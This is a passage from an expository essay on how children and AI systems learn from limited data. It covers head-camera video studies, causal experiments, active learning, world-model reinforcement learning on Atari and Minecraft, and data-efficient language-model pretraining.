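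The network trains on pairs of frames less than half a second apart, each frame divided into 1,024 patches. It receives the whole first frame but only about 100 randomly chosen patches of the second, and predicts the rest. Its error is the average squared difference between its prediction and the real second frame.

The few visible patches show too little of what things look like, so the network has to get their appearance from the first frame. It uses the patches to infer how the camera and the objects moved. For example, if one patch shows the handle of a cup slightly further left than in the first frame, the network's best prediction is that the rest of the cup moved left too.

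The researchers can then use these predictions to find which pixels in a new picture belong to the cup:

- **Perturb.** They shift one small patch of the cup and have the network predict the rest of the next frame. The predicted cup moves with the patch, while the table stays where it is.
- **Compare.** They measure how far each pixel moves between this prediction and the prediction without the shift. This pattern of movement is called optical flow.
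- **Aggregate.** They keep the pixels that moved more than a set amount, which gives the outline of the cup.

Other tasks use similar steps. The researchers measure optical flow by making another small change to the picture and seeing where it turns up in the prediction. They judge distance by measuring optical flow between the views from two side-by-side cameras, since closer things shift more.

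| Task | Result after training on BabyView |
|---|---|
| Following points between frames | Close to specialised networks on real video, slightly behind on synthetic video |
| Judging which of two points is further away | Over 90% correct |
| Finding the outlines of objects | About as good as networks trained on a large set of hand-drawn outlines, worse than the best one |
| Predicting what happens when a hand moves objects | Close to 100% on most of five kinds of event |

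Unlike the specialised networks, this one learned without labelled examples. Performance was similar on most tasks when the researchers trained it on only 132 hours of video from a single child. It also held up when the network saw that child's video once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within each day. Children experience events in order too, but training networks this way often causes them to forget what they learned earlier.

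The last row of the table reports the least demanding test. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was. A network could pass by moving the right object in roughly the right direction, so a score near 100% doesn't mean its predictions were precise. The researchers also showed the network where the hand would end up. The test covered whether objects hold together, support each other and pass on a push. It didn't cover object permanence, the knowledge that hidden things still exist, because the network processes only two frames at a time. It also didn't cover whether the network predicts that heavy things will be harder to move.

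The network did much worse when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames during training, even with the same total amount of visible information. It also did worse when they replaced the perturb-and-compare steps with a simpler way of matching parts of the two frames.

This design builds in some knowledge. Aw and colleagues wrote the steps for each task by hand, and they suggest that evolution could have provided something similar as fixed circuits in the brain. They argue that such programs are short enough to pass through the genomic bottleneck, while the network's picture of the world comes from experience.

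But the program for finding objects has a built-in assumption that parts which move together belong to the same object. Kellman and Spelke's four-month-olds seemed to use the same principle when they saw a rod moving behind a block. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn from a child's video which pixels move together, but not that a learner would discover for itself that this is a good way to divide the world into objects.

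### Why scenes were easier than words

The two studies used nearly the same recordings, but no one has directly compared the two kinds of learning, so any explanation of the difference is partly inference. The most likely reason is that video reliably shows whether each prediction about movement was right. If the network predicts that the cup will stay still and the cup moves, the next frame shows the mistake. Speech gives no such regular feedback about what is in view, because people often talk about things that have already happened or are about to happen.

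Experience with one object also helps a network learn more about how other objects behave than about what they are called. Cups, balls and spoons all tend to move as single pieces, so a network can learn this from any of them, whereas hearing "spoon" while seeing one teaches it very little about what "giraffe" means.

The learning methods also differed. Aw and colleagues designed theirs to extract movement from ordinary video, while Lin and colleagues mostly adapted standard methods for captioned pictures. Method matters even for physical scenes. V-JEPA 2, another network that learns from video, scored almost perfectly on the hand-and-object tests in its original form, but not when the researchers trained it on BabyView. A better method might therefore also learn more words from the same recordings.

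Lin and colleagues suggest several improvements, including following what people are talking about over longer periods, using gaze and pointing, and connecting words to actions. They have also set up a public challenge in which developers may train models only on BabyView. A model that learned words well under this rule would show the recordings contained enough information after all.

### What a head camera leaves out

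These recordings cover only a small part of a child's life. SAYCam's families recorded about two hours a week. A child awake for ten hours a day has seventy waking hours a week, so the recordings leave out about 97% of them. The 61 hours in Vong's experiment amount to about six days of waking life.

Shi and colleagues note that children start to learn their first words at six to nine months. At ten waking hours a day, a six-month-old has had about 1,800 hours of experience in a single family, twice as much as the whole of BabyView. BabyView's recordings come from more than 30 children, with an average of less than 30 hours each. The near-chance results therefore don't show that the networks would fail if trained on everything a child sees and hears. But they learned much more from similar amounts of captioned photographs, so a shortage of data isn't the whole explanation.

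The camera also misses some of what the child perceives while it is running. SAYCam's camera covers about 109 by 70 degrees, compared with about 200 by 135 for a person's two eyes. It moves with the child's head rather than her eyes, so it doesn't record exactly what she is looking at, and it can't record what she feels by touch. Because of all these gaps, the network learned from less than the child had, which makes its failure to learn words less conclusive and its success with physical scenes more impressive.

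The recordings also reflect the child's choices, such as what to pick up and when to turn round. A network can benefit from those choices but can't make its own. Aw and colleagues suggest that a future version could learn which hypothetical movements to try, and that researchers could compare these with the head and hand movements in BabyView. That version would still only predict the results of the movements. For example, it could predict what would happen if someone lifted a cup, but it couldn't test whether the cup is attached to its saucer by lifting it.

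## What acting adds to watching

A child who lifts a cup to see whether the saucer comes with it has two advantages over a child who only watches. She can tell what made the saucer move, because she made the change herself. She also gets her answer without waiting for someone else to lift the cup. A learner can have either advantage without the other. Someone who reads the results of a medical trial learns about causes without choosing the experiment, while a program that picks photographs for a person to label chooses its data without changing anything in the world.

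### Telling causes apart

Suppose a toy has a lever and a light that both change by themselves. A child who sees thousands of snapshots of it knows how often each combination occurs but not which part changes first.

| Lever | Light | Share of snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Down | On | 40% |
| Down | Off | 10% |
| Up | On | 10% |
| Up | Off | 40% |

In one model, a lever controls a light. The lever is down half the time, and the light is on 80% of the time when the lever is down and 20% when it is up. In another model, the light controls the lever through a small motor. The light is on half the time, and the lever is down 80% of the time when the light is on and 20% when it is off. Both models predict the same frequency for each of the four combinations of lever position and light state, so more snapshots cannot favour one model over the other.

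The child can find out more by holding the lever down. If the lever controls the light, the light will be on 80% of the time. If the light controls the lever, her hand overrides the motor and the light will be on only 50% of the time. If the light was on in eight of ten tries, the odds would shift about 7 to 1 in favor of the lever controlling the light. A hidden timer that controlled both parts would also leave the light on 50% of the time, so to tell the timer from the motor she would have to switch the light herself and watch the lever.

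Watching is sometimes enough to tell cause from effect. If two switches vary independently of each other but a lamp varies with both, and there are no hidden causes, then the switches affect the lamp. If the lamp controlled the switches instead, they would vary together.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find all the causal links among N variables. In each experiment, the researcher sets some variables at random and observes the rest. If she can set only one at a time, N − 1 experiments are always enough when N is more than 2, and in the worst case she needs them all. If she can set any number at once, independently of each other, she needs at most

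⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

Setting a variable A at random cuts it off from whatever normally controls it. If B still varies with A, then A affects B. If it doesn't, either the two have no direct link or B affects A, which can't be seen while A is being set. Each pair therefore needs another test, in which the researcher either leaves both variables alone or sets only B. She can test many pairs at once. With eight variables, she could set 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one experiment, then 1, 2, 5 and 6, then 1, 3, 5 and 7. For any pair, at least one of these experiments has one variable set and the other left alone. Since she has set variable 1 every time, she also needs a fourth experiment in which she sets nothing.

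| Variables | Experiments, setting one at a time | Experiments, setting any number at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 128 | 127 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

Many laboratories can set several variables at once, but not half of all the variables they are studying. For 128 variables with at most eight set together, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives 39 experiments.

These numbers are worst cases, and prior knowledge about which links are possible can lower them. They hold only if there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops and each experiment yields enough data to show every statistical relation exactly. One experiment could therefore require thousands of trials. For variables with hidden common causes, Eberhardt and colleagues could only conjecture that N experiments on single variables, or 2 log₂ N on groups, would be enough.

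### Choosing which data to collect

Suppose a machine has a dial with 1,000 positions and runs only at or above an unknown threshold. A learner who can choose what to try starts at 500. If the machine runs there, she tries 250, and each try halves the remaining range. Ten tries are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A learner who gets random positions has to wait for both the lowest position that works and the one just below it. This takes about 670 tries on average if no position repeats, and 1,500 if positions can repeat. Even narrowing the threshold to about ten positions takes around 200 random tries, compared with seven chosen ones.

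According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), the number of examples needed to learn a threshold with error at most ε grows in proportion to 1/ε if the examples are random, but only with log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many random examples but only three or four more chosen ones.

This saving is fragile, because a single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the dial. If the machine malfunctions on one try in ten, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 35%, and *Active Learning* (2020) notes that simple binary search works poorly with even a little noise. Trying each position seven times and going with the majority reduces the chance of any mistake to about 3%, but takes 70 tries. Repetition also helps only if the errors are random. The same survey reports that when none of the rules a learner considers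 is exactly right, choosing examples typically doesn't bring an exponential saving. An algorithm that the computer scientist John Langford helped design keeps that saving for thresholds under any kind of noise, but only until the required precision gets close to the noise level.

The saving can disappear even when the answers are perfect. If the machine runs only in a band of ten positions somewhere on the dial, a failure at 500 rules out very little. The learner may have to try every tenth position, up to 100 tries, before she finds one that works. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) shows that a helper who can supply a counterexample exponentially reduces the number of tries needed here. If the learner guesses that the machine never runs and the helper points to one position where it does, she can quickly find both edges. For some problems, one good demonstration therefore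 helps more than being able to choose what to try. With two or more dimensions, such as several dials, the worst case again needs about 1/ε examples.

A learner who chooses what to test can also miss things. If she assumes a single threshold but the machine also runs in a separate, lower band, her search may never go near that band. Random tries would eventually reveal it. Software that chooses laboratory experiments carries the same risk.

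### Kittens that rode and kittens that walked

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether active movement matters when two animals see much the same things. They used ten pairs of kittens and raised most of them in the dark until they were eight to twelve weeks old. For three hours a day, one kitten in each pair walked round a striped drum in a harness. The other rode in a small gondola that copied its partner's movements. The kittens that walked soon learned to put out their paws as they approached a surface, and they avoided a drop covered with glass. The kittens that rode did neither, although their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, these kittens behaved normally too.

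This fast recovery suggests that the riders could see but hadn't learned to use sight to guide their own movements. They may also have been bored. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that couldn't walk about also learned to avoid the drop if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. In 1970, Hein, Held and Gower let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. Each kitten could later guide its paws only with the eye it had used while walking. General weakness or fear can't explain this, but the kittens could still have paid less attention while they rode.

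In a related experiment published in 2013, Audun Dahl and colleagues taught a randomly chosen group of babies who couldn't yet crawl to drive a small motorised cart. When the researchers later lowered these babies and a group of non-drivers towards a glass-covered drop, only the drivers' hearts sped up. But the non-drivers had no passive rides, so the difference could come from travelling rather than from being in control.

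### What children do with objects

Toddlers also change what they see by handling toys. In 2012, Chen Yu and Linda Smith used head cameras to record toddlers and parents playing with unfamiliar toys. The toddlers were more likely to learn a toy's name if the toy was large and central in their view when the parent said it, which often happened when the child was holding it. Lauren Slone, Smith and Yu found in 2019 that 15-month-olds who gave themselves more varied views of toys gained more vocabulary over the next six months. This is only a correlation, since children who develop quickly might both turn toys more and learn more words.

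Sven Bambach and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by training image networks on what toddlers and parents saw as they played with the same toys. The networks recognised the toys better after training on the toddlers' views, which were closer and more varied than the parents'. So part of the benefit of handling an object comes from the views it produces, and a network can get that part from recordings without moving.

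Infants may also choose actions that fit what they want to find out. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a wall or to float without support. The infants explored these toys more than toys that had behaved normally. They tended to bang the toy that had gone through the wall and drop the one that had floated. They also learned what sound a toy made more easily if the toy had surprised them. In a later study by Jasmin Perez and Feigenson, the extra interest disappeared if the infants saw an explanation, such as a hole in the wall. This makes it less likely that they were just excited by something strange. To show that banging the toy taught them anything about solidity, researchers would have to test what the infants knew afterwards.

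### Children who can hardly move

Spinal muscular atrophy helps test whether children need to move about to learn, because this inherited disease severely weakens the muscles but mostly spares the brain. In 2002, Arnd von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and teenagers with the disease and found average intelligence in the normal range. That same year, James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer reported that toddlers who had never walked because of the disease did about as well as healthy toddlers at finding hidden objects.

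Crawling still seems to help in some cases. Joseph Campos and colleagues (2009) followed a small group of infants with spina bifida, a spinal condition that can delay crawling. The infants became much better at finding hidden objects after they started to crawl, whatever their age. But spina bifida can also affect the brain, and the study had no comparison group of healthy children.

These findings are compatible if crawling is one of several ways to learn about space. Children with spinal muscular atrophy can look where they like, and many can handle light objects, steer a wheelchair and ask someone to fetch or open things. As with blind children, losing one source of experience doesn't stop them from using others. This is strong evidence that a child doesn't need to walk to develop normal intelligence, but we can learn little from it about a child who has no control over what happens around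 her.

### Learning language by taking part

In *Constructing language* (2026, first published online in June 2025), Rowland, Westermann and colleagues propose that children actively build up language from what they hear. Their constructivist framework is meant to guide future theories, not to test one. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics summarises the paper's claim in *Brains over Bots* (2025) as that children learn faster than AI because of how they learn, not how much information they receive. Children combine what they see, hear and touch, crawl towards new toys, and point at things that interest them, which creates new chances to learn. These chances improve as children's movement and social skills develop.

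The institute illustrates the gap by saying that a person who learned at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 2 to 7 million words a year, that is 180 to 640 billion words, far fewer than recent models train on. The figure only measures how much text a model received, so it doesn't show that activity explains the gap.

The evidence that responsive conversation helps is better. In a 2014 study by Sarah Roseberry and colleagues, toddlers aged 24 to 30 months learned new verbs from a person in the room or on a live video call, but not from a recording of a call with another child. The recording contained the same kind of speech and pictures, but the person in it didn't respond to the child watching. Children don't always need a response, though. Nameera Akhtar and colleagues found in 2001 that two-year-olds could learn a word by overhearing adults use it.

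Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, tried to give a small language model some of these advantages. They trained it on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, cut into passages of three turns. They then tried two kinds of further training:

- **Preference training.** The model sees what a caregiver said, a suitable reply and a random one, and the training makes the suitable reply more probable. Some suitable replies came from real children and others from a larger language model.
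- **Reward training.** The model writes its own reply and receives a reward. In the four versions, the reward depended on shared words with a larger model's reply, similarity of meaning, another model's rating, or how probable the larger model found the reply.

The researchers tested the models on grammar, using BLiMP, and on telling a child's real reply from a random one of the same length. Guessing would score 50% on both tests.

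| Training | Grammar | Choosing the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM's mixed text (the organisers' model) | 72.2% | 58.1% |
| Conversation only | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| Conversation, then real children's replies | 55.6% | 68.4% |
| Conversation, then a larger model's replies | 55.5% | 64.9% |
| Conversation, then rewards for its own replies | 55.1 to 56.4% | 60.6 to 63.7% |

Conversation helped the model recognise a suitable reply, but its performance on grammar stayed close to chance. Learning from real replies improved the skill being trained, while practice at producing its own replies made the model slightly worse at that skill. Padovani and colleagues report that earlier attempts to train small models through interaction also failed to improve grammar, although one improved word learning.

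This is only weak evidence against Rowland and colleagues. The model's replies didn't affect what it heard next, and it couldn't ask about anything, so it had neither advantage that a child gets from acting. Its rewards also came from other language models, not from a person who understood or misunderstood it. The reward training was sometimes unstable, and the researchers describe their work as a pilot that didn't search thoroughly for the best settings.

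### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They say that human data are running out in important fields, and that a system that only imitates people can't discover what people don't know. A model trained on human thought from a few centuries ago might reason well in terms of Newton's physics, but getting beyond that physics took new experiments. Silver and Sutton also want rewards to depend on what happens in the world, because an expert who rates a recipe without cooking it may approve one that makes a bad cake.

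Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs in a formal language and produced 100 million more by trying to prove statements and having a program check the results. This shows that a system without a body can benefit greatly from its own attempts. But AlphaProof produced about a thousand proofs for each one it started with, and checking a proof is quick, so its success is not evidence that a system could learn efficiently where each attempt takes a day in a laboratory.

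In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that observation and action make up for each other's weaknesses. Learning from observation works well with large datasets and finds general patterns, but the learner can't choose what data to get next and struggles to separate causes from correlations. Learning from action can find new solutions, but it often takes an enormous number of tries. A robot or an animated figure may have 200 to 300 ways to move, so trying combinations at random is impractical.

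Observation can help action by reducing what the learner sees and does to a smaller set of useful patterns, by predicting the results of actions, and by identifying surprising situations to explore. Action can help observation by directing attention to informative data, or by producing varied data while the learner pursues another goal. A proposed controller would decide when to watch, act or replay memories. In people, something like this controller lets a toddler watch a friend use a new toy and then try it herself.

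Dupoux and colleagues call this controller a conceptual sketch and haven't built it. They suggest designing it through a process like evolution, which may need millions of simulated lifetimes, with each whole lifetime providing one data point. They think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. They give good reasons to combine the two kinds of learning but don't measure how much data this would save.

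### Learning to experiment from other people's records

A learner can read about interventions that someone else made, so the causal argument for action is weaker than it first appears. If the child's older brother writes down what happened each time he held the lever down, she can use his notes to distinguish the two models of the toy as well as she could by trying it herself. Judea Pearl, whose work underlies much of the modern theory of causation, has argued that systems trained only to find patterns in data can't reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that internet text isn't purely observational, because it includes scientific papers and accounts of people finding bugs in programs, which describe what someone changed, what happened and why.

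Researchers tested whether an agent could learn to experiment by imitation alone. Each problem had five variables with a new set of causal links. An expert program set each variable once, worked out the links, and then chose the best action to raise a particular variable. The agent learned only by copying the expert's recorded actions. Variable D never affected variable E in the training problems, even indirectly. The researchers then let the agent act for itself on problems where D had the strongest influence on E. It ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than those of simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whatever had produced the highest value before.

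In a version with ten variables, a signal showed which five mattered. The agent learned to experiment on only those five, even for combinations it had never seen. In a harder task, it had to change the colour, shape or texture of objects on a screen to find out which feature earned a reward. It learned this much better when it also practised predicting explanations of each result, such as "shape was the correct feature".

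The researchers also gave a text version of this task to the language model Chinchilla, which had only learned to predict text. After four worked examples in which two of the features had mattered, it could experiment to identify the third as the one that mattered in a new problem. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had also selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features.

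Lampinen and colleagues' results therefore depend on several conditions:

- The records include interventions and their results, made by someone who experiments well.
- The learner can intervene when it meets the new problem. In the five-variable task, watching at that stage wasn't enough.
- The new problem resembles the old ones in its variables and available actions. The experiments used small systems without feedback loops, and real problems are often much more complicated.
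- In the harder tasks, the learner also has explanations of what the experiments showed.

The agents in the simulated tasks could also draw on unlimited records and never saw the same one twice, so the experiments don't show that learning this way is sample-efficient. Lampinen and colleagues expect training that includes action to produce more reliable strategies, and they cite evidence that it can be more efficient in people, animals and machines. A model that has read many accounts of experiments may know to hold the toy's lever down, but if nobody has recorded what this particular toy does, someone still has to try it.

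## Learning more from each interaction with a world model

A learner can reuse the result of trying the lever. A child who remembers what the toy did can work out what would happen if she held the lever down for longer, without touching it again. Model-based reinforcement learning gives an artificial agent a version of this ability. The agent learns a world model from its own experience and then practices mostly inside that model, so it needs fewer real interactions but more computation.

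### Practising inside a learned model

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner's team introduced in 2023, repeats five steps:

1. **Act.** The agent plays for a while with its current policy.
2. **Record.** It stores what it saw, what it did, what reward it got and what it saw next.
3. **Fit.** It trains the world model to predict the next situation and the reward from the current situation and action. It draws on old records as well as new ones, which is called replay.
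4. **Practise.** Starting from a recorded situation, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts the result, and this continues for several steps. The agent then adjusts the policy to get more predicted reward.
5. **Act again.** The improved policy reaches new situations, and the new records correct the model where its predictions were wrong.

The practice step uses no real interaction. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that an agent with a good enough model needs the real environment only to build and improve the model. As an invented example, suppose that for every real step an agent takes, it practises by imagining 15 steps from each of 100 recorded situations. After 100,000 real steps, or about two hours of an Atari game, it would have taken 150 million imagined steps, or about four months of non-stop play.

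### How errors build up

Each imagined step starts from the previous prediction, so early mistakes affect everything after them. Suppose a model of a rolling ball adds 1 millimetre of error at each step and also enlarges any existing error by 10%. After n steps, the ball is out of place by

(1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1 millimetres.

This is 6 millimetres after 5 steps, 32 millimetres after 15 and more than a metre after 50. Training can make the problem worse because it pushes the policy toward whatever earns predicted reward, including situations where the model wrongly predicts a reward.

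Agents limit these errors by starting each imagined sequence from a real recorded situation and stopping after a few steps. To allow for rewards that would come later, they also learn a value function V, which estimates the total future reward from any situation. For a sequence of H steps, the estimated total is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H).

The r's are the predicted rewards, s_H is the last imagined situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. A longer sequence relies more on the world model and less on V, which may itself be wrong.

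Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) suspect in *EfficientZero V2* that the 15 steps DreamerV3 imagines are already too many. They derive an upper limit on the error of an estimate made from imagined steps, which falls to zero as the errors in the predicted situations, rewards and values do. Their agent relies more on the rewards it actually recorded early in training, when the model is still poor, and for its newest records. Later it uses the model to re-evaluate old records, because those rewards came from a policy it no longer follows.

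### Minecraft and physical robots

According to the LessWrong post, DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations. A player has to make a series of progressively better tools before mining a diamond, so the reward comes very late.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to get diamonds without playing the game at all during training. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then trained the agent to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, the agent practised inside the model, starting from recorded situations, with a penalty for straying too far from what the players would do. Using a hundredth of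 the data, Dreamer 4 did much better than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent trained on recordings.

Many video generators start from a noisy picture and predict the change that would clean it up. Hafner and colleagues found that this left small errors that grew from frame to frame, so they had their model predict the clean picture directly. They also added a little noise to the earlier frames while generating each new one, which made the model less sensitive to its own mistakes.

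The model learned most of what it could about the results of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings included the players' actions. This could make ordinary internet video useful for training, since it rarely comes with a record of people's actions.

Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can improve on recordings without live practice, but it isn't as sample-efficient as a person. Someone who played two hours a day would take more than three years to reach 2,500 hours. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get a diamond this way, but that doesn't mean it gets one reliably. And because it never acts in the game during training, it can't detect where its model is wrong.

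In the DayDreamer project (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues ran the whole loop on physical robots. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator. The researchers then began pushing it, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand the pushes or get back up. This is strong evidence that the loop can reduce the amount of real-world practice needed outside games, though walking is a much narrower skill than driving.

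### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps, about two hours, to learn each of 26 games. Researchers compare its score with that of a person and that of a player who moves at random:

(agent − random) / (person − random).

A score of 0 is therefore no better than random play, and 1 matches the person.

EfficientZero V2 chooses actions by searching inside its world model. It tries several, follows the promising ones further, and takes the one with the best predicted result. It then trains its policy to imitate these choices.

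Wang and colleagues report a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, but the game scores in their paper give 2.68 and 1.23. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games, but its results varied widely.

| Game | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
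| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. If an agent never gets across, its records contain no rewards, so its model can't learn where the reward is, and more imagined practice won't help. A person can guess the goal from seeing a chicken and a road. The LessWrong post similarly attributes the worst failures to missing priors. It counts nine games on which the person beat every agent in Wang and colleagues' comparison, mostly games with rare rewards or large areas to explore.

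EfficientZero V2's mean and median still seem to be the highest published for this benchmark. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) called the agent state of the art more than a year after its release. Two newer agents that train on imagined experience without searching have lower means, of 1.62 in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) and 1.65 in *Simulus* (2025). DreamerV3's mean is 1.12 in Wang and colleagues' table and 1.25 in *NASDAQ* (2026). *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports a mean of 1.80 and a median of 1.05 for an agent without a world model, but does not compare it with EfficientZero V2.

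An agent can also need much less real play without planning inside a world model. BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", has a mean score of 2.25 and a median of 0.92. It learns partly by predicting its own future internal states, but it doesn't use those predictions to plan or practise. Instead, it trains much more on its recorded play. At its best setting, it makes eight training updates per step of play, compared with one every four steps in the original deep reinforcement-learning agent for Atari.

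A larger network alone doesn't produce this saving. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports that making BBF's network about five times as large lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.72, probably because the network fitted its few records too closely. Training five networks of the original size instead and averaging their estimates of future reward raised the score to 0.96, but took about eight times as much computation as the single network. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the scores, and the experiments used fewer training updates than BBF's best version.

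### World models written as programs

A language model can also write its world model as a program. In Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati's *Tycho* (2026), a model playing ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games could write a game's rules in Python, test the code against its past moves and use it to plan. *Tycho* compared four versions of this system with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games, including one that wrote no program. The best version, which scored 88.5%, let the model decide when to ask a second agent to build the program.

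In another version, the system automatically repaired the program whenever it didn't match what had happened. These programs were much more accurate, but the score was only 83.1%. A program can reproduce every past move without identifying the goal of the game, so accuracy doesn't guarantee good decisions. Lehmann and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

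With the newer Claude Opus 5, the best version finished all 183 levels, using 61% fewer actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the cost as $2,986. Earlier in 2026, Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* reported a score of 58% with a similar approach and GPT-5.5. These results are all on the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that ARC Prize designed those games as an easier demonstration set, so the same scores on the private games would be more impressive.

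### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Developers have had little reason to make language models learn more from each page, since adding new text has usually been cheaper. Researchers have started to study how to train models when text is limited but computation isn't. The simplest method is to repeat the text. According to the LessWrong post, making up to four passes over the same text reduces a model's loss almost as much as using new text for each pass.

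Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (Yang et al., 2025) uses a model to produce new training text from existing text. The researchers find pairs of similar documents, train a model to write one document of each pair from the other, and then mix the new documents it writes into the training text. Ordinary training treats each document separately, but this method also lets the model learn how different documents express the same idea. It resembles practice in a world model because the extra examples come from a model of the real data.

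Yang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. It achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much distinct text. Each additional document tends to help less than the one before, so matching that gain would probably take less than 12 times as much distinct text.

In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) looked for a way to use more computation without a larger model. They first trained standard models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words. With the least text, models past a certain size did worse on new examples, though they fitted the training text better. The best size also depended on the test. Grammar scores levelled off at smaller sizes, while knowledge of which properties different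 kinds of things have kept improving in larger models.

The recursive transformer passes each token through the same block of weights several times, so it does more computation without needing new weights for each pass. On 10 million words, a version with 16 passes averaged 46.16 across three tests, compared with 45.07 for the best standard model. More than 16 passes slightly lowered the score. On 100 million words, a recursive model with 404 million parameters averaged higher than a standard model three times its size.

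Kim and colleagues instead kept their models large and relied on strong weight decay and averaging. As with the Atari agents, several medium-sized networks learned more from scarce data than one large network with standard settings.

| Method | Measured benefit |
|---|---|
| Up to four passes over the same text | Almost as good as 4 times as much text |
| Strong weight decay and several models (Kim and colleagues) | Projected to match 5.17 times as much text |
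| Kim and colleagues' methods in further training on mathematics | Better than 18 times as much text |
| Cellular automata before text (Lee and colleagues) | Up to 1.6 times as fast |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (Yang and colleagues) | Up to 60% of the gain from 20 times as much text |
| Recursive transformer (Gülbahar and colleagues) | 46.16 instead of 45.07, not converted into text saved |

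No one has shown that these savings multiply. If the first two did, their combined saving would be a factor of about 20, but the largest models train on at least 100,000 times as much language as a twelve-year-old has encountered. The saving for mathematics is larger, but it comes from a model that had already trained on a lot of other text.

### Whether the brain has a better algorithm

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning that no one has discovered yet. He guesses that, with the right algorithm, one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. The LessWrong post replies that priors, brain size, world models, replay and better use of data explain most of the gap. It adds that most of these require more computation, and estimates that training would need at least a thousand times what the best consumer card can provide.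 Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the gap as evidence that general AI isn't near, because no one knows how to close it.

Byrnes disagrees with the post partly over whether imagined practice counts as experience. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if later work showed that all but 100 of those games could be imagined, he would still consider the 40 million figure important for understanding how AlphaZero learns. A person who plays chess in his head isn't paying much attention to his surroundings, so imagined games take the place of other experience. If imagined practice counts, the Atari agent in the invented example had four months of practice rather than two hours.

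Which count is right depends on the purpose. If real trials are expensive, the agent should be judged by how many it needs, and Byrnes agrees that imagined practice is useful there. But his way of counting is fairer for judging whether the brain has a better algorithm, unless the brain also practises far more than people notice. A commenter under the post suggested that people run fast, unconscious simulations, which Byrnes finds implausible. There is some evidence of fast rehearsal in animals. When a rat sleeps, brain cells that fired in order along a route can fire in the same order again, several times faster. No one has shown that this adds up to anything like months of practice for every two hours awake.

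The best evidence for a missing algorithm is what known methods still can't do. EfficientZero V2 scored zero on Freeway, and the measured savings in language are small compared with the gap. The commenter who suggested unconscious simulations also suggested that the missing piece might be planning in large steps. People plan this way, as in "find iron, then dig deeper", while most world models predict one small action at a time. Errors would build up far less over ten large steps than over 20,000 small ones.

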